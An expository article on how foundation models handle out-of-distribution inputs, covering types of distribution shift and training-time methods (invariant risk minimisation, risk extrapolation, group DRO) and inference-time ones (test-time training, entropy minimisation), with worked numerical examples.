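# Training-time and inference-time methods for out-of-distribution inputs in foundation models

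## What out-of-distribution inputs are and when a system can respond to them

A foundation model is a model that developers train on broad data and then adapt or prompt for many tasks. The most familiar are the large language models behind chatbots, but others work with images or video. Users then give these models inputs that differ from the training data, such as a question about last week's news, a scan from a new machine, or a request in a format that none of the training examples had. An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it is unlikely under the training data or lies outside what those data cover. It is *in-distribution* (ID) when the data cover inputs of its kind well. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) illustrates the difference with a machine translation system trained on United Nations documents. New United Nations documents are in-distribution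 for this system, while teenagers' chat messages are OOD, even though the task is still translation.

*Training-time methods* prepare a model for out-of-distribution inputs before deployment by changing the data, the training objective or the fine-tuning recipe. *Inference-time methods* are applied after a particular input arrives. Which of the two can help depends on what has changed between training and use, and "out-of-distribution" covers several different kinds of change.

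### Ordinary training as the baseline

The standard recipe is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). Given n training examples, each an input xᵢ with a correct output yᵢ, and a loss ℓ that measures how wrong a prediction is, ERM picks the model f that minimises the average loss:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

For a language model, x is the text so far, y is the next word or word fragment, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to y.

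Learning theory gives conditions under which low average loss on a training sample implies low expected loss on the distribution P that produced the sample. In deployment, inputs come from some other distribution Q. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) writes the expected loss under Q as the expected loss under P plus a term for the change in distribution. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimizes average loss on the training sample, does not control this term.

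Zhao's toy example shows how the term can grow large. The label is +1 or −1, and a core feature determines it in every *environment*, meaning a subset of the data collected under one set of conditions, such as one hospital. A second feature matches the label with a probability that varies by environment. This is a *spurious feature*, one that predicts the label in the training data but not under other conditions. If it matches the label 95% of the time in every training hospital and is easier to learn than the core feature, ERM may well produce a model that relies on it. That model would be right 95% of the time in the training hospitals, but only 10% of the time in a new hospital where the feature matches the label 10% of the time. Because the match rate is the same in every training hospital, their data can't show that the feature is unreliable.

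### What can change

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs x and outputs y in training and the one in use. The joint distribution p(x, y) factors in two ways, as p(x) p(y | x) or as p(y) p(x | y), and each of the three classical types of shift holds one factor fixed.

Under *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the rule from input to output, p(y | x), stays the same. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a taxonomy of the field, mentions sentiment classifiers that are trained on product reviews and then applied to reviews of products released later. The later reviews use new vocabulary, but what counts as praise has not changed.

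*Label shift* changes how common each output is without changing p(x | y). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a hospital that trains a pneumonia classifier on chest X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the classifier flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, because diseases cause symptoms and only the frequency of the disease has changed. But the correct diagnosis for a given image can change. If the true rate rises from 0.1% to 5%, the prior odds go from 1:999 to 1:19, and by Bayes' rule the odds of pneumonia given any particular X-ray rise about 53-fold. A method that assumed covariate shift would keep August's odds for each X-ray and underdiagnose pneumonia.

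The assumption also makes it possible to correct the classifier, because its rate of each kind of error, given the true diagnosis, is the same in January as in August. Lipton and colleagues use those rates and the classifier's outputs on unlabelled January images to solve a system of linear equations for w(y), the ratio of each diagnosis's new frequency to its old one. They then retrain the classifier by minimising the ERM sum with each example's loss multiplied by w(yᵢ). The method requires that every diagnosis appear in the training data and that the classifier can tell the diagnoses apart at least somewhat.

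*Concept shift* changes the rule p(y | x) itself. The NLP taxonomy's example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and a compliment in a mascara review. (That taxonomy calls this type "label shift", a term whose meaning varies across papers.) The same input has two correct outputs, so even a system that applies the old rule perfectly will not produce the new output. Adding the missing context, here the product category, can fix this, because "software: it doesn't run" and "mascara: it doesn't run" are different inputs that a single rule can cover.

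The proportions of groups within the data can also change. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of real-world shifts, treats a dataset as a weighted mixture of domains. In *subpopulation shift*, every domain in the test data also occurs in training, but with a different weight. The paper's example is a filter for toxic online comments. Comments that mention certain demographic groups are a small minority of the training set, so a filter can do badly on them and still have good average accuracy. Developers therefore look at the worst group's accuracy. *WILDS* uses the term *domain generalisation* when the test domains are absent from training, as with data from a new hospital. The two cases can be hard to tell apart in practice, since a group may be present in training but very rare.

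Foundation models also face *missing knowledge*, which fits these types less neatly. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, give the example of asking a model from before 2023, "Which team does Messi play for?" The model may favour Paris Saint-Germain over Inter Miami. Formally this resembles concept shift, because the same question now has a different answer. But the question is worded in an ordinary way, so a check that looked only at the input would class it as familiar, even though the fact needed to answer it is outside the training data. Facts in private documents cause the same problem, even when no time has passed since training.

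The last type is a *new combination of familiar parts*. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) defines it as a case where every part and combining rule in the test appears in training, but no type of combination in the test does. For example, a model that has learned from "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" must carry out "jump twice and turn left". *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023) applies the same idea to images made of several small figures, called sprites. Each sprite in the test images must occur somewhere in training, but the arrangement need not. If one sprite is entirely new, the test no longer measures recombination, though it may still be worth running.

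These types can coincide. When the input fully determines the output, covariate shift and label shift can both hold, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out. The types are useful because most of them specify something that stays fixed, and a learner needs something fixed, as a short proof by Zhao shows. Two worlds can have the same correct outputs everywhere except in a region of inputs that occurs in use but never in training, where their correct outputs are opposite. Both worlds produce identical training data, so any learner returns the same model in both, and that model is wrong in the region in at least one of them. The proof applies to learners that have only the training data. A learner can get around this limit with an assumption about what stays stable or with information from another source.

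### Several training distributions, some of them secret

A modern foundation model has several training distributions, not the single one assumed so far. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text or images, then tune it on pairs of instructions and responses, then usually train it further on people's preferences between answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, define OOD separately for each stage. An input is OOD for stage k if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for example because its probability is below a threshold τₖ or it lies outside the region the data are estimated to cover. It is OOD for the model as a whole if it is OOD for at least one stage that matters to the task.

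Their example is a coding instruction in an unusual format. Pretraining covered plenty of similar code, but instruction tuning never included the format. If the model fails, it has failed to follow an instruction, and giving it more facts about programming would be the wrong fix. The definition leaves much open, especially how to set the thresholds. Almost any long passage is improbable word for word, so "unlikely" has to mean unlikely compared with something. Still, it is more useful to ask which training stage an input is OOD for than to ask only whether it is OOD.

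Often nobody outside the developer can tell whether test data differ from the training data. Wang and colleagues call a stage's distribution fully observable when a representative sample is available, partially observable when there are only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset, and unobservable when there is no sample at all. Pretraining data are often partially observable or unobservable. The NLP taxonomy uses the term *assumed shift* for cases where researchers suppose that their test data differ from the training data but do not, or cannot, check. If they are wrong, they can overestimate the model, because, as Zhao warns, a benchmark that resembles the pretraining data will make a model look robust.

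Researchers have found partial ways around the secrecy of training data. One is to train a small model on data that are fully known. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a character-level model from scratch on synthetic children's stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, so a typo is an OOD input by construction. This settles whether an input is OOD, but only for a toy model. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that handle images and text, instead measures how much its images overlap with the training data of open models, argues statistically that the overlap is low, and extends the argument to closed models. That extension is an inference that the closed models' own data could overturn.

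Research on *OOD detection*, which aims to recognise and reject unfamiliar inputs, uses "out-of-distribution" more narrowly. There the term mostly means that an input belongs to a new class or has a new meaning, as *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains, so a familiar object under strange lighting often would not count. Detecting an unfamiliar input is also different from answering it correctly. If a detector rejects every image from a new scanner, it prevents errors on those images, but the hospital gets no diagnoses from them.

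### When a method acts and what it does

Methods for handling out-of-distribution inputs differ in when they act, during training or at inference, and in what they do. A method can change the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets), add information, add computation, or have the model decline to answer. These two distinctions are separate, since a method used at inference can also change the parameters. The table classifies the main methods by both.

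| Method | How it works | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance objectives | Favour features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment | Training | Changes parameters |
| Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) | Minimises the worst loss over a specified set of distributions | Training | Changes parameters |
| Data curation | Selects, weights, filters or adds training data | Training | Changes parameters |
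| Test-time adaptation (TTA) | Adjusts the model, its prompt or a stored cache with unlabelled test inputs | Inference | Often changes parameters |
| Test-time training (TTT) | Takes training steps on a self-supervised task, on retrieved examples or on examples given with the task | Inference | Changes parameters |
| In-context learning | Places examples or other material in the prompt | Inference | Adds information |
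| Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) | Fetches documents and gives them to the model with the question | Inference | Adds information |
| Tool calls | Run a calculator, a program or a search | Inference | Add computation or information |
| Chain of thought | Has the model write intermediate steps before its answer | Inference | Adds computation |
| Verification | Checks a candidate answer by repeated sampling, a trained checker, a tool or outside evidence | Inference | Adds computation, sometimes information |
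| Abstention | Withholds the answer or passes the case to a person | Inference | Declines |

Test-time adaptation (TTA) and test-time training (TTT) don't fit neatly into the division between training-time and inference-time methods, because both act at inference and can change the model. In one form of TTT, the system updates its parameters on a small task built from the incoming input, such as predicting a hidden part of it, before answering. This happens at inference, like retrieval, but it changes the parameters, like fine-tuning. It therefore shares fine-tuning's limit that an update can store only what is in the data used to make it.

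Published classifications group methods for handling out-of-distribution inputs differently. Yang and colleagues classify in-context learning, retrieval, fine-tuning and test-time training as "domain adaptation", since all of them fit a model to a particular domain. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, separates retraining, on-the-fly adjustments such as prompting or retrieval, and uncertainty assessment. Wang and colleagues group test-time adaptation (TTA) with training-time methods, because both respond to a shift by adjusting the model. They contrast these with "agentic" systems, which diagnose the input, choose among several responses and check the outcome. They originally claimed that the agentic approach included all the model-adjusting methods, but withdrew the claim because it confused when a system intervenes with what it can do at that point. For example, a system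 cannot go back and train on data from different hospitals after it receives a question.

An example of theirs shows why both axes matter. A clinician asks a model about a new drug for an unfamiliar patient group. Suppose that the drug won approval after pretraining ended, that the patient is on dialysis and few training records concern such patients, and that the clinician wants the reply in the hospital's own dosing template. The question then combines missing knowledge, a subpopulation shift and a format that instruction tuning did not cover. (Wang and colleagues call several shifts at once a "compositional shift", which is not the same thing as a new combination of familiar parts.)

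Training-time methods can address the patient group and the format. Developers can add records of dialysis patients, or use DRO to give that group's errors more weight if the training data include the group and label it. An invariance objective might discourage the model from relying on one hospital's note-taking habits. More varied instruction tuning would bring an unusual template closer to the training data. None of these methods can supply a trial result that did not exist when developers collected the data. A later round of fine-tuning could add the result, but only for clinicians who use the model afterward.

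TTA could use the clinic's unlabelled records to adjust to how its notes and measurements look. But those records don't include what the drug does, and Wang and colleagues argue that no feasible change to the parameters will help with this kind of gap.

Retrieval can supply the missing knowledge by fetching the drug's official label and the trial reports. If the trials excluded dialysis patients, though, the documents describe other people and leave the question about dialysis patients unanswered. A completed template in the prompt would show the model the format. A calculator can work out a dose from body weight. Once the label is in the prompt, chain of thought may help the model combine what the label says about how the body clears the drug with what pretraining data say about dialysis. Both parts are then familiar, but their combination is new. Verification can catch a wrong figure by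 comparing the draft with the label, but it cannot find an error in the evidence they share.

If no study covers patients like this one, the system should decline to give a dose and refer the clinician to a specialist pharmacist. To do so, it has to detect that the documents it retrieved, though fluent and relevant, concern a different group of patients.

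## Theory of invariance and robust optimisation in training

A bound in *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) shows where a training-time method's assumption about the shift enters. Take a spam filter that a developer trains on existing users' mail (the source) and applies to a new user's mail (the target). For every classifier h in the class H that the developer chooses from,

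ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of h on source and target. The divergence d(S, T) is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees on source mail and how often it disagrees on target mail. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H achieves.

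To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On the target, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most ½ d above their rate on the source, which is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

The developer can estimate the source error from labelled mail, and the divergence from unlabelled mail by training a classifier to tell the two users' mail apart. But λ depends on the new user's labels. If this user counts newsletters as spam and everyone else wants them, no filter suits both, and the developer can't detect the problem from unlabelled mail.

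*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that no learner with labelled source data and unlabelled target data can guarantee low target error from covariate shift and a small divergence alone, or from covariate shift and a small λ alone. In each case, some labelling makes the learner err on at least half of the target inputs with probability at least one half. In one example, the source inputs are the odd multiples of a tiny number, all labelled 0, and the target inputs are the even multiples, all labelled 1. Covariate shift holds because no input has two labels, and the divergence is tiny because the points interleave. The available classifiers output 1 below some cutoff and 0 above it, so the one that best fits the source is wrong on almost the whole target.

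The same paper shows how this affects reweighting, which gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target inputs. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere, while all target inputs lie above 0.9. The best single cutoff for the source is 0.7, so ordinary training predicts 0 on the whole target. Reweighting uses only the source examples above 0.9 and predicts 1. If the target labels are all 1, reweighting corrects every error, but if they are all 0, it makes every prediction wrong. The learner has the same data in both cases. Lipton and colleagues' correction for the pneumonia classifier avoids this problem only because it assumes that the disease looks the same on an X-ray in January as in August.

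### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, assume that some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, including those the model will meet later. Their smallest example has two inputs, where x₁ is a cause of y and x₂ is an effect of it:

x₁ = noise of variance s
y = x₁ + noise of variance s
x₂ = y + noise of variance 1

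The variance s is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Least squares on the pooled data gives x₂ a weight of about 0.94, because x₂ is nearly a copy of y. If a new environment fixes x₂ at a million, the prediction is off by more than 900,000. A regression on x₁ alone fits the training data less well, but its best weight is 1 in every environment.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) searches for such a relation. It splits the model into a representation Φ, which computes features from the input, and a classifier w on top. Writing Rᵉ for the expected loss in environment e, the ideal version is:

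minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w must also minimise Rᵉ(w∘Φ) in every environment e separately

Each constraint contains a minimisation of its own, which makes the problem very hard to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraints with a penalty. The distance between w and each environment's best classifier would be an obvious choice, but in the example above it jumps abruptly at exactly the representation that ignores x₂. They use the gradient instead. For a convex loss, w is optimal in an environment exactly when the gradient of that environment's risk with respect to w is zero. And because Φ can absorb any rescaling of w, they can fix w at the number 1 and train only Φ:

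minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + γ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1‖² ]

The gradient is non-zero whenever scaling all the model's outputs slightly up or down would lower the loss in that environment. The constant γ sets how strongly training penalises a non-zero gradient.

In the two-input example, let Φ = a x₁ + b x₂ with squared loss. The gradient is 2(E[Φ²] − E[Φy]), and it is zero when

(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) s + b² = 0

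With one environment, a curve of pairs (a, b) satisfies this, including the least-squares solution, which relies on x₂. With two values of s, the bracket and b² must both be zero, so b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1. The ordinary loss term rules out a = 0, which always predicts zero, so the predictor uses only x₁, with weight 1.

### Colored MNIST

To test IRM with a neural network, Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from a standard set of handwritten digit images. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so a classifier that identifies every digit's shape perfectly has 75% accuracy. They then coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the final label in 80% of images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. Using colour alone would give 85% accuracy in training and 10% in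 the test.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM loses about 17 percentage points of accuracy in training and gains about 50 in the test. It comes close to the greyscale model, which cannot use colour, although nobody specified that colour was the problem. It did require a label for the environment each image came from. Developers often throw this information away when they shuffle their data, as happened with the original digits, which came from different writers under different conditions.

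The result depends on how the environments are built. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes another coloured version of the digits, with two colours for each label, and splits the training data into environments in two ways. One split has four environments, each with a fixed colour per label, and the other mixes the two colours in ratios of 60:40 and 40:60. IRM, run with the original code, did no better than ERM on either split, while a greyscale model worked perfectly. One possible reason is that, if the labels shared no colours, colour would predict the label equally well in every environment and would pass IRM's test.

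The practical penalty also differs from the ideal objective. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces Colored MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour. In a family of such environments, the only predictors that satisfy the ideal constraint are one that always outputs zero and one that uses shape alone. Arjovsky and colleagues' earlier proof that the practical penalty finds invariant predictors covers only a particular linear family with enough varied environments.

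*Invariant Risk Minimization* also discusses where IRM is likely to matter. When people label images by looking at them, the rule from image to label is much the same everywhere, so ERM has a good chance of succeeding. The paper suggests that IRM has more room to help when a model predicts one part of its input from another, which is how language models are pretrained.

### Risk extrapolation

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, compare the environments' losses directly. Their simpler variant, V-REx, penalises the variance of the risks across the m training environments:

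minimise Σₑ Rᵉ + β · Var(R¹, …, Rᵐ)

On Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses only colour errs on 20% of images in one training environment and 10% in the other, while a perfect shape classifier errs on 25% in both. If the training objective is the sum of the two error rates plus β times their variance, it equals 0.30 + 0.0025β for the colour classifier and 0.50 for the shape classifier. Minimising it therefore favours the shape classifier once β exceeds 80, even though that classifier makes more errors in both training environments. Networks train on a smooth loss rather than error rates, so the real threshold differs.

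V-REx can help where IRM does not when only the inputs change between environments and the rule p(y | x) is fixed. The full input then already has an invariant relation to the label, so IRM has nothing to remove, but V-REx still pushes the model to improve where its loss is high. However, V-REx doesn't distinguish a poor fit from noise that no model could predict. In the two-input example, the correct regression on x₁ has a mean squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other because y is noisier in the second. V-REx penalises this predictor, while IRM does not.

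### Distributionally robust optimisation

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) starts from a set 𝒬 of distributions that the developer wants to be ready for:

minimise over θ: max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

where θ stands for the model's parameters. One choice of 𝒬 is a *divergence ball*, which holds every distribution within some distance ρ of the training distribution P, by a measure such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This needs no knowledge of what might change. A very small ball acts much like ordinary regularisation, the family of techniques that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. A large one admits distributions that will never occur, for instance one made up mostly of mislabelled examples, and the model pays in accuracy to be ready for them.

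*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses prior knowledge to keep the set realistic. It divides the training data into groups and lets 𝒬 contain every mixture of those groups. In data about whether two sentences contradict each other, for example, words like "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction, so contradictory pairs without such words form one group. The worst mixture puts all its weight on a single group, so *group DRO* minimises the loss of the worst group. The method needs group labels during training but not at inference.

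The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group alongside the model:

1. Start with equal weights.
2. Draw an example from some group g and compute its loss.
3. Multiply q_g by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on that example, multiplied by q_g.

The method gives more weight to groups with high loss, so they have more influence on training. Sagawa and colleagues found that its running time was within 5% of that of ordinary training.

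Suppose that 95% of the training data belong to a majority group and 5% to a minority, and that training can arrive at one of two predictors:

| Predictor | Majority error | Minority error | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 40% | 3.9% | 40% |
| B | 8% | 10% | 8.1% | 10% |

ERM picks A and group DRO picks B. If the model is currently A, with equal group weights and η = 1, one update for each group raises the minority's weight from 50% to 59%. Which predictor has the lower overall error in deployment depends on m, the minority's share of inputs. A's error is 0.02 + 0.38m and B's is 0.08 + 0.02m, so they are equal at m = 1/6. Below that share, a developer who chooses DRO accepts more total errors to protect the minority. That may well be the right choice, but it depends as much on whose errors the developer thinks matter as on what shift they expect.

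In this example, a fixed weight above 1/6 on the minority would also have selected B, without an algorithm that adjusts the weights. Sagawa and colleagues prove that for convex losses, under mild conditions, the DRO solution is always optimal for some fixed weighting, but finding that weighting requires solving the DRO problem. For non-convex losses, which neural networks have, there may be no such weighting. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points where DRO achieves a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every fixed weighting gives 1.0.

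### When these methods fail

Group DRO protects only against mixtures of its training groups. On Colored MNIST, with the two training environments as groups, a colour-only classifier has a worst-group error of 20% and a shape classifier has 25%, so group DRO selects the colour classifier. That classifier's error is between 10% and 20% on any mixture of the training environments, but 90% in the test environment.

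Krueger and colleagues' other variant, MM-REx, extends the set by allowing negative weights. A weight of 1.5 on the first environment and −0.5 on the second describes data where colour is wrong 25% of the time, which makes shape and colour equally good predictors of the label. The test environment corresponds to weights of 8 and −7. This extrapolation works if a difference between the training environments becomes larger in deployment. It does not protect against a new kind of change, such as a different style of handwriting. Zhao makes the related point that robustness guarantees in general may rest on a threat model that natural shifts do not follow.

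Group DRO can also fail, however the groups are chosen, because large networks can fit every training example. The losses and gradients are then close to zero in every group, so reweighting the groups has little effect. Sagawa and colleagues saw this when they trained networks to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, few of whom were blond men. ERM and group DRO both fitted the training data, and each classified only 41.1% of the worst group correctly in the test. A much stronger penalty on the size of the parameters prevented the perfect fit. ERM then fitted the rare group poorly and its worst-group accuracy fell to 37.8%, while group DRO's rose to 86.7%. On Waterbirds, their set of bird photographs, the stronger penalty raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy by less, from 76.9% to 84.6%. Even then, the networks overfitted small groups more than large ones, so Sagawa and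 colleagues also tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the size of the group and C is a constant, to increase the weight on small groups.

IRM's main weakness is the number of environments it needs. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a model with E training environments and d spurious features whose strength varies between environments. With linear models, unlimited data and non-degenerate environments, IRM's best solution is the predictor that uses all and only the invariant features if and only if E > d.

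For example, suppose a model is trained on data from two hospitals, with two spurious features that have equal noise. The features average 1 and 2 times the diagnosis label in hospital 1, and 2 and 1 times the label in hospital 2. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum averages 3 times the label in both hospitals. The sum therefore counts as invariant under IRM, and using it lowers the training error. In a third hospital where both features have the opposite relation to the label, relying on the sum would lead to wrong predictions. Training data from that hospital would have shown that the sum is not invariant. Colored MNIST is an easier case because it has more environments (two) than spurious features (one). Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more spurious features than environments.

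Their result for non-linear models is worse. They construct a predictor that ignores spurious features on inputs near those of the training environments and behaves like the ERM solution everywhere else. Its IRM penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of spurious features grows, so its objective value is almost the same as the correct predictor's. On a sufficiently different environment where the spurious correlations reverse, its accuracy is close to zero. The same construction works against V-REx and similar objectives. Training on enough environments to cover the whole space would rule it out, but ERM or DRO should then do just as well. The proof shows that a bad solution can score well on the objective, but not how often training finds one. The Colored MNIST network could have learned such a solution but, judging by its test accuracy, mostly did not.

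### Necessary conditions and worst-case bounds

*Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that these methods do not consistently beat ERM on benchmarks. It separates the conditions that are sufficient for a model to be optimal in every domain from those that are necessary. In this framework, the two necessary conditions are that the model is optimal in each training domain and that its representation keeps all the information about the features that determine the label. A classifier on top of the representation cannot recover any of that information once it is lost.

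A model will generalise to new domains if it is optimal in the training domains and meets one of three further conditions: its representation contains only the invariant features, the training domains cover every combination of causal and spurious features, or the model stays optimal under every transformation of the data that preserves the causal features. In each case, the training data must also cover the full range of the causal features. Researchers can't check these sufficient conditions with only a few domains, and a method that encourages one of them can violate a necessary condition.

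Aligning representations, a popular method that makes features follow the same distribution in every domain, is a clear case. In the earlier hospital example, 0.1% of X-rays show pneumonia in August and 5% in January. If the features have identical distributions in both months, the classifier flags the same share of patients in each, so its error rates for the two months must add up to at least 4.9 percentage points. A classifier that never diagnoses pneumonia has a total of 5.1. Other methods fail for different reasons. V-REx can force a model away from the optimum in some domains when the best achievable loss differs between domains. Randomly changing colours in training images is harmless for many objects but removes the information needed to label a traffic light. Compressing the representation tends to keep simple features like texture and lose shape. In one of Vuong and colleagues'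 tests, heavier compression cut accuracy on sketches from 82.6% to 44.1%.

Their first necessary condition applies only under the assumption that, once the causal features are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. Colored MNIST violates this assumption because the colour follows the flipped label and so carries information that the digit's shape lacks. In training, the predictor that generalises is right 75% of the time, while a colour-only predictor is right 85% of the time. Requiring optimality in every training environment would therefore exclude the predictor that IRM is designed to find.

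*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) presents a method for finding how badly a given classifier could perform in a new domain. The user supplies data from the source domains and a causal diagram, which shows which variables influence which and marks the mechanisms that may differ in the target domain. The method then finds the classifier's largest target error across all causal models consistent with the data and the diagram.

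With one binary input x and a binary label y, this is a small optimisation problem. There are two possible values of x and four ways y can respond to it (always 0, always 1, the same as x, or the opposite), which gives eight combinations, each with a probability. If the diagram shows that the target shares one source's mechanism for y, the probabilities of the four responses must match those in that source. The worst-case error is the highest error possible under these constraints. For larger problems, the paper represents the mechanisms with neural networks and searches by gradient descent. A further algorithm, Causal Robust Optimization, searches for the classifier with the lowest worst-case error.

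One of their examples also corrects a common reading of the invariance literature. In it, a label y depends on ten direct causes and some noise. A variable w predicts most of that noise in the source domains but not in the target, and a variable z is an effect of y through a mechanism that is the same in every domain.

| Classifier uses | Error in source 1 | Error in source 2 | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|
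| The causes and w | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The classifier with the lowest training error fails, as the case for IRM would suggest. The causal classifier is perfectly stable, but its error rate in the target is five times that of a classifier that relies on z, an effect of the label. Using z was safe because its mechanism was known not to change, and the user has to supply that knowledge in the diagram. A specialist might be able to draw such a diagram for a few clinical variables, but nobody has a comparable one for the text that a language model reads.

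## Theory of adapting the model or reasoning longer at inference

With the training-time methods above, a developer must decide in advance what may change and what will stay fixed. At inference, the input is available and carries some information about the distribution it came from. For example, a noisy photograph suggests that the next ones will be noisy too. But the input has no label, so a method that learns from it needs a substitute.

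### Test-time training

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, use a second task whose labels cost nothing. A program rotates an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network predicts the angle. The network is shaped like a Y, with shared layers that compute features, a main branch that recognises the object and another branch that predicts the rotation. The method works as follows:

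1. During training, minimise the sum of the main loss l_m and the rotation loss l_s.
2. When a test image arrives, make randomly cropped and flipped copies of it, rotate them, and take gradient steps on l_s to adjust the shared layers.
3. Classify the image with the adjusted shared layers and the unchanged main branch.
4. Discard the adjustment (the standard version) or keep it as the starting point for the next image (the online version).

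The standard version takes ten gradient steps per image, and the online version takes one. Keeping the adjustment from one image to the next makes sense only if successive images come from the same distribution or one that changes gradually.

A small linear model shows why practice at predicting rotations could help with recognising objects. Let the features be Ax, the main prediction v·Ax and the auxiliary prediction w·Ax, with squared loss for both. One gradient step of size η on the auxiliary loss changes the main prediction by

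η (y₂ − w·Ax)(v·w)‖x‖²

where y₂ is the auxiliary label. Suppose the main prediction is too low by 1, the auxiliary prediction is too low by 0.8, v·w = 0.5, ‖x‖ = 1 and η = 0.1. The step then raises the main prediction by 0.04, which is the right direction. If v·w were −0.5, the same step would lower it by 0.04.

More generally, a small step changes the main loss by about −η⟨∇l_m, ∇l_s⟩, so it helps when the two tasks' gradients point in similar directions. Sun and colleagues proved that one sufficiently small step lowers the main loss whenever this inner product exceeds a positive constant, provided the main loss is convex and smooth and the gradients are bounded. Because neural networks don't have convex losses, Sun and colleagues also measured the inner product on 75 sets of corrupted images. Its correlation with the improvement in test error was 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89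 for the online one.

Nobody can check this condition on a deployed input, because ∇l_m depends on the missing label. When the label is binary, its two possible values give main-task gradients in opposite directions, but the rotation update is the same for both. So, to first order, an update that lowers the main-task loss for one value raises it for the other. The impossibility results for domain adaptation still hold, and TTT avoids them by assuming that the main and rotation tasks are related.

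That assumption failed for airplanes. When Sun and colleagues applied the standard version to video frames, accuracy rose from 15.5% to 21.6% on dogs and from 66.7% to 77.8% on ships, but stayed at 70.2% on airplanes. Most of the airplane frames they inspected had black margins on two sides, which reveal the rotation, and a picture of an airplane in open sky often has no clear upright orientation.

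Online TTT also differs from the search for invariant features in that it can forget the training distribution. Sun and colleagues compared it with a method that learns one representation for both the training images and the unlabelled test images. Online TTT had lower error on 13 of 15 corruption types, even though the other method had the whole test set from the start. They attribute this to the shared representation having to suit both distributions, while TTT only has to suit the current one.

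### Entropy minimisation

TTT requires the developer to include the second task in the original training. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, present a method that works on an already trained classifier, using only the classifier's own predictions. It minimises their entropy,

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability of class c. Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability. The reason for minimising it is that confident predictions are more often correct.

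For a single prediction, this can't correct anything. Take a yes-or-no label with logit z, so that the probability of yes is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The derivative of the entropy is

dH/dz = −z·p(1 − p)

At z = 0.4, p is about 0.60 and the derivative is about −0.096. A gradient step of size 1 therefore moves z to about 0.50 and p to 0.62, whether or not yes is the right answer. If z starts at −0.4, it moves to about −0.50, so in both cases the prediction becomes more confident but never switches between yes and no.

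Tent can change predictions because it updates parameters shared by a whole batch of inputs. It adjusts only the network's normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each feature, divide by a standard deviation, multiply by a scale γ and add a shift β. Tent recomputes the mean and standard deviation on each test batch and takes a gradient step on γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the parameters. In a test, updating all the parameters instead never improved on the unadapted model.

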